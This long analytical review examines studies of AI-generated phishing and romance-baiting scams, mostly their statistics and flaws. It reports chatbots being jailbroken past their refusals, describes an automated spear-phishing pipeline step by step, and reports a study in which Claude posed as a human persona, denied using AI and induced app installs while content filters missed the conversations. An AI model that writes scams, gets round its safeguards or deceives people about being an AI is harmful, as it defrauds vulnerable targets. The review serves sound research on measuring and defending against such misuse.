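Later reports of the finding left out its most important comparison. Microsoft's Digital Defense Report (2025) gives the click rate of AI-automated phishing as 54%, against 12% for "standard attempts", but omits that human experts also reached 54%. PC Gamer then ran the headline *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*, which goes on to say "than human ones". The 4.5 figure compares tailored emails with one piece of lightly edited spam, and a human-written email beat the same spam by the same factor.

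### What an hour of phishing would earn

Heiding and colleagues also estimated whether phishing pays better than an honest job. Their model comes down to

profit per hour = (payoff × click rate × conversion rate − cost per email) × emails per hour − hourly wage.

The payoff is the attacker's gain from each successful theft, which the researchers set at $136 based on industry estimates. They subtract a wage because the attacker could have spent the time on paid work. They assume each automated email takes one minute of human time and costs five cents, four for the models and one for the sending address.

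With 53.8% of people clicking and 2.35% of clicks leading to a theft, each email brings in $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or about $1.72. After deducting the five cents per email, the attacker makes about $100 an hour from 60 emails. Subtracting the average US hourly wage of $34.55 leaves a profit of about $66.

That depends heavily on the click rate, which came from volunteers who were expecting emails. Czybik and colleagues measured about 10% among university staff. At that rate an email brings in 32 cents and an hour earns about $16, which is $18 less than the US wage. An attacker who could otherwise earn only the global average wage of $2.25 would still make $14 more an hour. An attacker breaks even at a click rate of about 20% if the alternative is the US wage, and at less than 3% if it is the global wage.

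The conversion rate is even less certain. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate for phishing, so they borrowed from marketing, although responding to an advertisement has little in common with typing a password into a phishing site. In marketing, the median share of clicks that lead to the action the advertiser wants is 2.35%. Their low and high values, 0.6% and 7.9%, come from the real estate and food industries.

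Heiding and colleagues could have used a measurement from real phishing. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded 4.8 million people visiting phishing pages over a year. At least 7.42% of visitors gave away their login details and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. The rate may have changed since 2020, and it may be different for tailored emails. With modern security, a click alone is also often not enough to compromise a computer, as *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) points out. But 7.42% is close to the top of the range that Heiding and colleagues considered, and it changes the answer for an attacker in a rich country.

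| Click rate | Conversion rate | Hourly profit after US wage | Hourly profit after global wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.8% | 2.35% (marketing) | $66 | $98 |
| 10% | 2.35% (marketing) | −$18 | $14 |
| 53.8% | 7.42% (real phishing) | $288 | $321 |
| 10% | 7.42% (real phishing) | $23 | $55 |

The researchers acknowledge that these figures leave out the time it takes to turn a stolen password into money. The minute per email is also a guess. A fully automated tool might need much less, which would raise the hourly profit further.

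A more serious problem is that the comparison with human experts combines the cost of one method with the click rate of another. The model includes 30 minutes of expert time for every recipient, which gives a loss of $31 an hour at the US wage and the median conversion rate. Half an hour is about right for a person who researches each target and writes to them individually, but the 54% click rate in the same calculation comes from an email that the experts wrote once and sent to everybody.

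If the experts had spent half an hour on that email and sent it to 24 people, they would have made about $48 an hour. With 30 recipients, they would have made more than the automated tool. The same flaw affects the control group, whose recycled spam is assumed to take 15 minutes per recipient. On that assumption, ordinary spam earns less than $2 an hour, but criminals send a lot of it because the same text can go to a million people.

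The claim that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable also depends on counting the cost of the experts' labor again for every recipient. Automation has its clearest advantage when the targets have so little in common that each needs a separate email. The right comparison in that case is with a person who writes to each target individually, which nobody in this experiment did.

Hourly profit also ignores the cost of building the tool. The researchers put this at 260 hours of work, worth $16,120 at a machine learning engineer's wage. They calculate that an attacker would need about 9,900 targets to earn it back at the global wage and the median conversion rate. With a click rate of 10%, the same calculation gives about 69,000. Finding and looking up that many people would still take only a few months at one minute each, and a criminal who got the tool from somebody else would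 need far fewer targets.

### The same models as spam filters

Heiding and colleagues also tested whether models can recognise phishing. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o rate how suspicious each of 381 emails was from 0 to 100, and counted any score of 50 or more as an alarm. Claude caught 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97.25%) and raised no false alarms. GPT-4o did much worse, catching only 15% of the emails that the tool had written to the volunteers and flagging two legitimate emails.

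Claude's score depended heavily on the mix of emails. The researchers had produced 301 of the 363 phishing emails with their own tool and prompt, some for the volunteers and most for invented people, and Claude caught all of them. The ten emails it missed were all among the 53 ordinary phishing emails from public collections and a researcher's inbox, of which it caught only 81%. Some of those 53 date from 2007 and may have been in the model's training data, which should have made them easier to catch.

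The absence of false alarms is weak evidence, because only 18 of the emails were legitimate. A filter that wrongly flags one legitimate email in ten would still make no mistakes on 18 of them about 15% of the time. The false alarm rate matters because most email is legitimate. The researchers cite an estimate that about 1% of all emails are phishing, which means about 10 phishing emails and 990 legitimate ones in every 1,000. A filter with a 10% false alarm rate would then give 99 wrong warnings and about ten correct ones. Even at 1%, about half of its warnings would be wrong. Telling those rates apart takes hundreds of legitimate emails, preferably including many that resemble the phishing emails, such as real invitations from researchers the recipient has never met.

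When asked for its reasons, Claude often cited the sender, as the volunteers had. The sender was a useful clue because the researchers wrote from addresses they had bought for the study. That clue would be missing if an attacker wrote from a colleague's hijacked account, as in the university exercises of 2023.

In a smaller test with 20 emails, the models did better when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what its purpose was. Asked about suspicion, Claude got every email right, but a model from the French company Mistral also began to flag many honest emails. The tests date from the autumn of 2024 or earlier, and the companies have since replaced all the models.

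The researchers estimate that screening with models from 2025 costs only $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails. At their lowest conversion rate, they calculate that screening with Anthropic's Claude Opus pays for itself once 1.12% of emails are phishing, which is close to the estimated share today. That threshold seems to assume that people click on every phishing email they receive. With the 54% click rate from the experiment, it would be about 2%, and with a more realistic rate, higher still. A higher conversion rate or a cheaper model would lower it.

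### Nine emails to older people in California

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to the FBI. For *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, published in September 2025, Reuters reporters had chatbots write several dozen phishing emails aimed at this age group. The chatbots' developers had trained them to refuse such requests, but their safeguards prevented neither this study nor the one with students.

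The reporters chose the nine emails that seemed most likely to fool people. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI had written them. The emails made offers such as free coffee and grocery discounts, or asked whether people were interested in a new charity. Heiding sent them to 108 unpaid volunteers from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study of behaviour and email. Links in the emails led to a page that explained the study, and nobody lost any money.

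Twelve of the 108 people clicked, or about 11%. Each person received one to three emails, and *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a total of 268, so the click rate per email was about 4.5%.

The lower figure is the one to compare with other tests, because the 11% counts people who may have had three chances to click. Reuters quotes the security company Proofpoint, whose clients sent millions of test emails to their own employees in 2024 and fooled them with 5.8% of the emails. Per email, the older volunteers clicked slightly less often than those employees, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

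The test also doesn't show that older people are easier to fool than younger ones. The students in Heiding's study clicked more than ten times as often per email as the older volunteers, but they were expecting emails matched to their details, and many of them got an offer based on their own research. The older volunteers got the same few templates with a name filled in, and the chatbots had no information about them except their age group.

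Heiding and Lermen report that Meta's models were the most successful, with 8 clicks from 91 emails. Grok had 3 from 83 and Claude 1 from 22, while the 73 emails by ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none. Reuters warns against ranking the chatbots by these numbers. Each email made a different offer, and a free coffee may appeal to more people than a charity does. The researchers' online summary, *Jailbreaking AI Models to Phish Elderly Victims*, puts the click rate of the best single email at about 9%, twice the average, so the choice of offer probably mattered a good deal.

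The study's volunteers knew that it was about email and got several messages within a few days, which may have put them on their guard and lowered the rate. But the reporters had picked the most persuasive emails out of several dozen, which probably raised it. Reuters notes that a criminal could do the same, but the result still describes the best emails these chatbots produced rather than typical ones.

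Heiding and Lermen call the twelve people "compromised", which is an overstatement because they only opened a link. If the rate Oest and colleagues measured applied here, about one of the twelve would have lost money. One of the twelve, an 85-year-old retired doctor called Thomas Gan, had clicked on an offer of discounts that he told Reuters he didn't need. The previous Christmas, he had given his card details to a real scammer who claimed he owed delivery fees, but his bank stopped the $200 payment.

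The test shows that chatbots can produce phishing emails that some older people will click on, which is evidence of possible harm. Its main gap is that it included no emails written by people. To measure uplift, Heiding and Reuters would have had to send such emails to some of the volunteers. Anyone could have written an offer of free coffee in a few minutes, and it might have drawn just as many clicks.

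## A field experiment on 7,741 university staff

In the Harvard-led experiment with students, the experts' single email for everybody did as well as the model's personal ones, so it remained unclear whether researching each victim is worthwhile. Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. They sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students.

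### Four kinds of email

The researchers searched the web for staff email addresses, as an outsider would, and found public information connected to the addresses of 4,010 employees. They found nothing about the other 3,731, who therefore got only generic emails. The experiment compared four kinds of email:

- **Automated spear phishing** went to 3,310 people with public information. Language models compiled a profile of each person, chose a sender and wrote the email.
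- **Manual spear phishing** went to 100 people, picked at random from those with public information. A senior researcher with experience in phishing wrote to each of them.
- **Model-written generic phishing** went to 2,165 people. GPT-4o drafted three emails, and the researchers picked an invitation to a two-minute survey about communication at the university.
- **Human-written generic phishing** went to 2,166 people. It asked them to change their password for Nextcloud, the university's file-sharing service, and closely followed emails from earlier phishing exercises.

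Heiding and colleagues had used large commercial models over the internet, while Czybik and colleagues ran small, freely downloadable models on their own hardware. They did this partly because the university's privacy rules required it and partly because they assumed a careful criminal would avoid leaving traces with a company such as OpenAI.

An automated process produced the emails in four steps. A Google search for each staff member's email address returned up to five web pages, and a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) extracted what each page said about the person. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 merged the extracts into a profile. Phi-4, a model of the same size, used the profile to pick the sender most likely to appeal to that person from twelve invented ones, who dealt with subjects such as conferences, training courses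 and international exchanges. A second copy of Phi-4, which the researchers had trained further on sample emails by GPT-4o, wrote the message. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four with inappropriate content.

These models are far weaker than the best commercial ones. When the researchers tried ChatGPT on a few people who had consented, it produced better profiles. They therefore regard their click rates as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

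At seven minutes per target, the human author needed 11 hours and 40 minutes for all 100 emails. The human and the models started from the same five pages per person. The human read them directly, but the model that wrote the emails received only a profile compiled by two other models, so it lacked any detail that they missed or garbled.

A week before the first phishing emails, all staff received the warning that the university required. It linked to training material and told staff to delete suspicious messages without clicking, even if they thought these were part of the exercise. The phishing emails went out over two weeks.

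| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Share of delivered emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated spear phishing | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Manual spear phishing | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, model-written | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a rate of 10.0% for automated spear phishing, but they calculated it from emails sent and their other three rates from emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, that rate is 10.4%.

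The human expert did more than twice as well as the models. With 99 recipients, the expert's rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so chance can't explain the lead. But the expert was one person, and another might have done much better or worse. Nothing in the experiment supports treating the expert's rate as an upper bound for more advanced models, as Czybik and colleagues do. A better model could beat someone who had two minutes to write each email.

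### Did personalisation almost triple the clicks?

According to the paper's summary, spear phishing with language models "almost triples the click rate" of generic phishing. The exact figure given is 2.74, which seems to be the click rate for all spear phishing (10.8%) divided by the rate for all generic phishing (3.9%). That would include the 24 clicks on the human expert's emails. Without those emails, the ratio is 2.6.

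A more serious problem is that the two kinds of email went to different groups of people. Everyone who got a spear-phishing email had public information online, but about 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people who had none. The two groups may differ in how often they read email, what they expect to receive and how readily they click. The survey invitation provides some evidence that they do, because its click rate was 6.8% among people with public information and 3.2% among those without, although the text was identical.

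Czybik and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They divided the people with public information into three groups by profile length, and in each group they randomly chose 200 people to receive a generic email instead of a personal one. Half got the survey invitation and half the password reset. The random assignment allows a fair comparison, and the detailed results are in an appendix.

| Length of profile | Automated spear phishing | Generic, model-written | Generic, human-written |
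|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| All three groups | 10.4% | 6.8% | 4.9% |

The rates in the bottom row are clicks divided by delivered emails. The appendix's figures for the generic emails, 6.0% and 4.7%, are again shares of emails sent. Automated spear phishing drew about 1.5 times as many clicks as the model's generic email and 2.1 times as many as the human-written one. Compared with both generic emails together, the ratio is 1.8, with a margin of error from about 1.2 to 2.5. Personal emails probably worked better, but "almost doubles" describes the result more accurately than "almost triples".

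The comparison with the model's own generic email is the less certain of the two, because only 18 of the people with public information clicked on that email. The true ratio could be from about 1 (no benefit) to 2.4. With the kind of test Czybik and colleagues use, the difference falls just short of statistical significance if we count delivered emails and is just significant if we count sent emails.

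The choice between the two matters more than it should because an unusual number of survey invitations never arrived. Among people without public information, 79% of survey invitations were delivered, compared with 88% of password resets. According to the paper, some of the addresses may have been out of date. But the researchers had split these people at random, so both halves should have had about the same number of outdated addresses. Something else must have stopped more of the invitations, perhaps the sender's domain or the way the system sent them.

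Even the ratio of 1.8 may overstate the value of personal details, because the emails also differed in topic. The personal ones mostly offered conferences, seminars and research collaborations, while the generic ones were about a survey and a password. Bethany and colleagues had found that a change of topic and sender could alter click rates more than fourfold. Braunschweig's staff had also seen fake password resets before, in two exercises in 2024 with click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. No staff in the experiment received a generic conference invitation, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the topic alone.

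### Why people with long profiles clicked less

People with long profiles clicked about half as often as the others, 6.3% against 12.7% and 12.1%. One would expect the opposite, because the models had the most information about these people to make the emails persuasive. Each group had over a thousand people, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

People with long profiles don't seem to have been more careful in general. Ten of the 183 who received a generic email clicked on it, the same as among people with short profiles. Personalisation more than doubled the click rate for people with short profiles, from 5.5% to 12.7%, but raised it by less than one percentage point for people with long ones. Ten clicks in each generic-email group is too few to be confident about this.

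Czybik and colleagues think that the extra information made the emails vaguer. When a model knew a single fact about a technician, it used that fact. When it had a page and a half about a professor, it paraphrased, left out specifics and drifted towards general remarks. They support this explanation with three measurements of the words in the texts:

- They compared each profile with the web text behind it, on a scale where 0 means no words in common and 1 means the same words in the same proportions. A typical score (the 60th percentile) was 0.4 for short profiles, 0.28 for medium ones and 0.2 for long ones.
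- They counted how much of each profile reappeared in the email. The median was 18% for short and medium profiles and 17% for long ones.
- They compared the 15 most frequent words in the profile with the 15 most frequent in the email. The overlap was very low (0.1 or less) for 65% of people with short profiles, 62% with medium ones and 70% with long ones.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The profile scores differ a lot, but a summary of a long text usually shares less of the text's wording than a summary of a short one, even when the summary is good. The two measurements that involve the emails themselves hardly differ between the groups, and such small differences seem unlikely to explain a click rate half as high. Because 17% of a long profile is more text than 18% of a short one, the emails to people with long profiles may have contained more personal detail. None of the measurements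 show whether a detail was correct or whether the recipient would have cared about it.

Another possible explanation is that many people with long profiles are senior academics, who regularly get dubious conference invitations and offers to collaborate and have learned to ignore them. This would explain why they resisted the personal emails, which were mostly about those things, but clicked on the generic ones as often as anybody else. The human expert's results could help to decide between the explanations. If the expert also did badly with people who have long profiles, the recipients were probably the reason, and otherwise the models probably were. But the paper doesn't break down the expert's 24 clicks by length of profile.

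*Engineered Persuasion*, a survey at Brigham Young University, suggests that more information about the target can make a model's phishing emails more persuasive when that information is correct. In the survey, 180 American workers typed in facts about their own jobs, and GPT-4o used those facts to write eight phishing emails to each person. The participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing. They said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases when the model had only their workplace, and in 43.0% when it also had their name, job title, duties, a coworker's first name and a shared project.

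The participants supplied these facts themselves, so the model couldn't confuse anyone with somebody of the same name or rely on an outdated web page. Even so, a third of the comments about personal details were negative, mostly because a detail was vague or didn't fit. One participant who had received an email about lesson plans said, "I don't do lesson plans". A model that works from web pages has many more chances to make such mistakes, and a long profile gives it even more.

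The models in Braunschweig evidently captured some of what university staff respond to in general, though the researchers helped by supplying the senders. The models were poor at modelling individuals. For the people they had most material on, their personalised emails did barely better than a single text sent to everybody. An expert who had the same web pages and seven minutes per person got more than twice the models' overall click rate. The researchers' trial of ChatGPT suggests that larger models may do better, but it compared only profiles, not clicks.

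### What a click cost

The models were much cheaper than the expert. Generating emails for all 4,010 people with public information took about 50 hours on one graphics card, or 45 seconds per email. Czybik and colleagues estimate the cost at $100 for renting the card and $20 for web searches, which is three cents per email. (Their introduction gives a different figure, $150 for 3,310 emails, which would be about four and a half cents.)

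The paper doesn't work out the cost per click, but it follows from

cost per click = cost per email ÷ click rate.

The expert's cost depends on the wage. The table uses the average US and global wages from Heiding and colleagues' profit model, and the Russian wage from their 2024 preprint.

| Author | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | $0.03 | 10.0% | $0.30 |
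| Expert at $34.55 an hour (US) | $4.03 | 24.2% | $17 |
| Expert at $5.47 an hour (Russia) | $0.64 | 24.2% | $2.60 |
| Expert at $2.25 an hour (global) | $0.26 | 24.2% | $1.10 |

A click obtained with the models costs about a fiftieth as much as one obtained by an expert on a US wage, and about a quarter as much as one obtained by an expert on the global wage of $2.25 an hour. However, few people with a senior researcher's knowledge of phishing work for that wage, and someone who does might get fewer clicks. The models' cost leaves out domains, a server and the time needed to build the system, though the expert would also need domains and a server.

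For an attacker with a limited list of targets, the cost of each extra click matters more than the average cost per click. Suppose the list has 1,000 people about whom public information is available. At the rates measured in Braunschweig, a generic email would get about 59 clicks and cost almost nothing. The models' emails would get 104 clicks for $30, or about 66 cents for each of the 45 extra clicks. The expert's emails would get 242 clicks, and each click beyond the models' 104 would cost about $29 at the US wage or $1.70 at the global wage.

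Whether that is worth paying depends on how much a click earns. Under the main assumptions of Heiding and colleagues, 2.35% of clicks lead to a theft and each theft brings in $136, so a click is worth about $3.20. At that value, an attacker in a rich country would earn more by leaving the writing to the models, but one who could hire a real expert at the global wage would earn more by hiring the expert, at least until the list of targets ran out.

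Most criminals don't have a fixed list of targets, and their limit is time. In the 11 hours and 40 minutes that the expert needed for 100 emails and 24 clicks, one graphics card could produce about 930 emails, which would get around 90 clicks. An attacker who wants more can rent more cards, while experts are hard to find and slow to train. Writing to all 3,310 people by hand would have taken the expert 386 hours, or nearly ten working weeks. The model's messages were less persuasive than the expert's, so in this experiment the uplift over an expert came entirely from price and scale.

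Spam filters might not reduce this advantage by much. The university let the experiment's emails through, but the researchers report that when they tested its commercial filter on their attacks, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. The models kept reusing the same few sender names, which the researchers suggest a filter could have used to catch the campaign, but a criminal could invent more names.

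Many clicks on the personal emails may also have come from curious people who would never have typed in a password. In a short questionnaire, 14 people who had clicked on automated spear-phishing emails rated curiosity as a much stronger motive than avoiding trouble. That is only 14 out of 330, but their answers fit the content of the emails. The study recorded clicks but not passwords, so the difference in real harm between the personal emails and the generic password reset may have been smaller than the click rates suggest.

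### Brigham Young's text messages

In September 2026, a month after the Braunschweig results came out, local news outlets in Utah reported a seemingly opposite finding. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* gave success rates of 28% for AI-generated messages and 21% for human-written ones, and reported that AI matched or beat humans in 80% of cases. The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) reported the same figures.

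The numbers match a pilot study from June 2024, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues), which compared text messages by GPT-4 with ones by students. They can't come from *Engineered Persuasion*, the same group's later paper and the university's newest on the subject, because GPT-4o wrote every email in it.

The researchers asked volunteers about their jobs, their hobbies and something from their homes that they had recently posted on social media. They turned the answers into short instructions, such as a request for a phishing text to a young man who posts pictures of his pepper plants. GPT-4 and 99 students received the same instructions. The students, who came from a cybersecurity programme and an honours course on deception, had practised writing phishing messages in class. They had 15 minutes to write up to four. The researchers discarded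 incomplete and obviously poor student messages before choosing at random from the rest, which should have raised the quality of the student sample.

About a month later, 25 of the volunteers came to an interview, where each was given 12 messages printed on paper, half written by GPT-4 and half by students. They ranked the messages from most to least likely to make them click, then put a marker at the point where they would stop clicking. The study counted every message above the marker as a click, though nobody received an actual text message.

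By this measure, GPT-4's messages succeeded 42 times out of 150 and the students' 32 times. A difference of ten messages among 25 people could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Francia and colleagues estimate that the odds of a click were 1.43 times as high for GPT-4, with a range from 0.85 to 2.45, so the students may have been slightly better. The average rankings were almost the same, at 6.41 for GPT-4 and 6.58 for the students (lower is more convincing). The topic mattered more than the author, since people said they would click on 38% of the messages about their job but on fewer than 20% of those about a hobby or a social media post.

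The claim that GPT-4 won or tied in 80% of cases appears to be a misreading. Francia and colleagues calculated an 80.3% probability that GPT-4's messages have any overall advantage, given their data and a cautious starting assumption. By the same calculation, there is only a 20% chance that GPT-4 raises the odds of a click by more than half.

KSL also reported that people are 2.3 times more likely to click on a message that mentions a coworker than on one from a generic organisation. This figure probably comes from *Engineered Persuasion*, where the odds of choosing to click were 2.29 times as high for emails with the most personal information as for those with the least. Odds are the ratio of clicks to non-clicks, so they exaggerate the difference when clicks are common. The share of people who said they would click rose from 31.9% to 43.0%, a factor of 1.35. That share was about 1.5 times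 as high for emails that mentioned a coworker as for emails from a department or organisation, but the coworker emails also contained more personal details of other kinds.

The two studies therefore conflict much less than the headlines suggest. In Utah, a large commercial model was compared with students who had about four minutes per message, and both started from facts the targets had provided. In Braunschweig, small models had to find the facts on the web and were compared with a senior researcher. GPT-4 may well write as persuasively as a trained student, even though a chain of small models falls well short of an expert at finding out what matters to a stranger. The Braunschweig result is also much stronger evidence about real attacks, because it is based on whether thousands of people clicked in their own inboxes.

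## Week-long conversations in a study of romance-baiting scams

Most of the tests so far counted clicks on a single message. Romance-baiting takes weeks of daily chat, which gives the fraudster time to learn what the victim wants and fears. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, examined how much of this work language models can take over. They interviewed scam industry insiders, had volunteers text with a model and a human for a week, and checked whether content filters recognise such conversations as scams.

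### Three stages and a captive workforce

Gressel and colleagues call the stages of the fraud Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers send out huge numbers of opening messages, such as a text that seems meant for someone else. The workers find out each person's age, job, family situation and experience with investing, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They move the rest to an encrypted messaging app, where a dating site's moderators can't monitor them.

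The Line lasts weeks or months. The worker poses as an attractive, successful person, writes every day and slowly brings up this person's skill at investing. One survivor had played a woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask for details about it.

In the Sinker, senior staff take over the account and introduce the victim to a fake cryptocurrency platform. The first small investments appear to make a profit, and the victim can often withdraw some of it. After larger deposits, the scammers respond to every withdrawal attempt with invented fees and technical errors, until the victim runs out of money or gives up. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

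Much of this work happens in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. According to *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in the region's scam operations, and most of them came because they were lied to about the job or the conditions.

The Line stage helps explain the trafficking. It requires many people to write to strangers all day, and few would keep doing that for little pay if they were free to leave. Mishra (2026), in *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres*, describes workers held by confiscated passports and growing debts, made to work shifts of up to 19 hours, and tortured if they miss their targets. One Thai worker had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to another compound. One person Gressel and colleagues interviewed got out of Myanmar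 only after the family paid $40,000.

### What insiders use models for

Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 115 low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors; 30 people higher up, including team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists; and five scam victims. They found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts in the field, and the victims through a Chinese support group. For safety, they took notes instead of recording the interviews.

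Accounts from scam workers who have escaped and are in touch with a charity are good evidence of how the work is organised. They are weaker evidence of how common any practice is, because these workers are not a random sample.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported daily use of ChatGPT, and 30 mentioned reaching it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Managers had told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Workers used ChatGPT to give rough drafts a particular tone, translate messages, or write the next reply after they pasted in the whole chat. "It is all ChatGPT now, I do not speak a single word English", one said. A minority described early attempts at automation, such as having a model write many versions of the wrong-number text or letting one worker answer several victims at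 once.

Some of these 34 people may have worked in the same compounds, so their unanimous accounts may not be independent. But separate evidence supports them. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates security threats, examined software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used for *Deceptive by Design* (2026). One translation program included a chatbot, built on GPT-4, that stores facts about a profession and suggests replies in character. Another program offered automatic replies and a way to pass targets from one worker to the next. Some of these features are also common in ordinary sales software, so C4ADS had to infer the criminal purpose from the interviews, the marketing and the tools for hiding a user's identity.

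None of the insiders reported that a model ran the whole Line stage. They said that trafficked workers still cost less than access to a company's models, though the paper gives no figures for either. The researchers expect falling prices to make models the cheaper option.

Gressel and colleagues also conclude that 87% of the labour is routine conversation that a model could take over. The figure comes from one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, whose structure they reconstructed from floor plans drawn by survivors and staffing data confirmed by the personnel department. About 260 people worked on the Hook and the Line, and the other 40 or so handled the Sinker, management, money laundering and technology. The researchers count all 260 as replaceable because the Hook and the Line are repetitive, scripted and almost entirely in text.

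The 87% is the share of one workforce whose main task is chatting. It is based on headcount, so it doesn't measure how much of each person's day, or of the industry's labour, a model could do now. The same workers also register accounts with bought identities and sometimes appear on video calls using face-swapping software. Other divisions may have different proportions, though the split itself seems common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described handing victims over to senior staff.

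### A week with two partners

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers through the first author's university and related networks. Four took part in a pilot, and 10 of the remaining 32 dropped out, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. Most of the 22 who remained had a university degree. The researchers told them that the study was about how people form relationships online. They also said that participants would be texting with two people on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day each, over seven days, but one of the two was a language model.

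The model's messages came from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised the conversations. Each morning the software gave Claude a persona, the day's agenda, summaries of the previous days and the last 20 messages. The software also split long replies into short messages, added typos and delays, and restarted the chat after a long silence if the participant seemed open to it. The persona was a tech-savvy professional in their early thirties from an Indian city, always of the opposite sex to the participant, and the conversation stayed platonic. On the fourth day the persona pretended to be ill to win sympathy.

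The human partners were university staff who took part during working hours after six hours of training. They had similar personas and the same general plan, based on real scam manuals.

At the end of the week, before learning about the AI, participants rated statements about each partner from 1 to 5. The table shows the model's lead in standard deviations of the difference between a participant's two scores. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two partners really inspired equal trust.

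| Scale | What a typical statement asks | Model's lead | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Would this partner want to listen? | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Connection | Did the chats make you less lonely? | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliability | Would this partner keep a promise? | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Online trust | Were you comfortable sharing personal details? | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| Overall | Average of the scales | 0.64 | 0.007 |

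(The paper labels these effect sizes *r*, but they fit its p-values only as Cohen's *d*, which is what the table assumes.)

Twenty-two people are enough for this comparison because each rated both partners and so served as their own control. The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but its size is much less certain. The model's true lead could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1 standard deviations, or from small to very large. The model did best on questions about listening and worst on the two scales closest to what a fraudster needs, where its lead could be due to chance.

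The result also depends on who the human partners were, and the paper doesn't report how many people played that role. If there were only two or three, the model may just have outperformed a few people who weren't very engaging. Ruling this out would require more human partners, not just more participants, and preferably some partners who are good at this kind of conversation.

Gressel and colleagues regard their human partners as a conservative stand-in for real scam workers, who have weeks of training and months of practice and work under the threat of violence. But a real worker may be chatting with dozens of people at once, and so can give each of them less attention than a staff member with a few participants can. Real workers also have ChatGPT, while the paper mentions no such help for the human partners. If a syndicate's workers already paste in chatbot replies, the uplift is the gain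 from removing those workers, which this experiment didn't measure.

Participants typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model and seemed to enjoy talking to it. One called its company "almost addictive", and several praised its attentiveness. Some had doubts, usually because their partner knew so much. When one participant asked whether the persona was using AI to answer, it said it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. When Claude forgot a participant's name, it apologized for being forgetful, and the participant accepted the apology.

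After learning that one of their two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the model's messages must have been recognisably different. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight, but hindsight can only explain why people felt they had known all along, not how they picked the right partner. Participants didn't act on the difference during the conversations because the researchers had told them that both partners were human, so the deception might fail more often with people who have been warned about such chatbots.

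### Ten installations against four

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The request stood in for a scammer asking a victim to install a fake trading platform. When the model asked, 46% of participants (10 people) installed the app, compared with 18% (4 people) when a human partner asked.

The paper calls the model's rate "significantly higher" but reports no test. The same 22 people received both requests, so whether the difference is significant depends on how many of them installed both apps, which the paper doesn't report. If all four who complied with the human's request also complied with the model's, the difference is significant (p = 0.03). If only three did, p rises to 0.07, and if none did, to 0.18. The model may well have been more persuasive, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on trust.

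The requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the model recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext. On the fifth day, the model's persona had mentioned helping a friend improve the app, so installing it looked like a favour to someone the participant had come to like. A fair test would have given both partners the same app and the same story, or swapped them between participants.

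Both rates are weak evidence of how many people would send money to a stranger. According to the instructions in the December 2025 preprint by Gressel and colleagues, the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, and on the seventh day the persona mentioned that the study was ending. Many participants may have seen the request as one more task in a study that was paying them. The Pioneer's *Amrita university finds AI is accelerating online scams, trafficking networks* (2026) mistakenly reported that the AI complied with requests 46% of the time, when it was the participants who complied with the AI's requests.

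### Why the filters found nothing

Gressel and colleagues also tested three filters that companies offer to chatbot developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. Sending real victims' conversations to outside companies would have been unethical, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long dialogues covering the Hook and the Line. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the dialogues. The researchers did the same for two other kinds of scam and for ordinary chats. They counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

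| Dialogues (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
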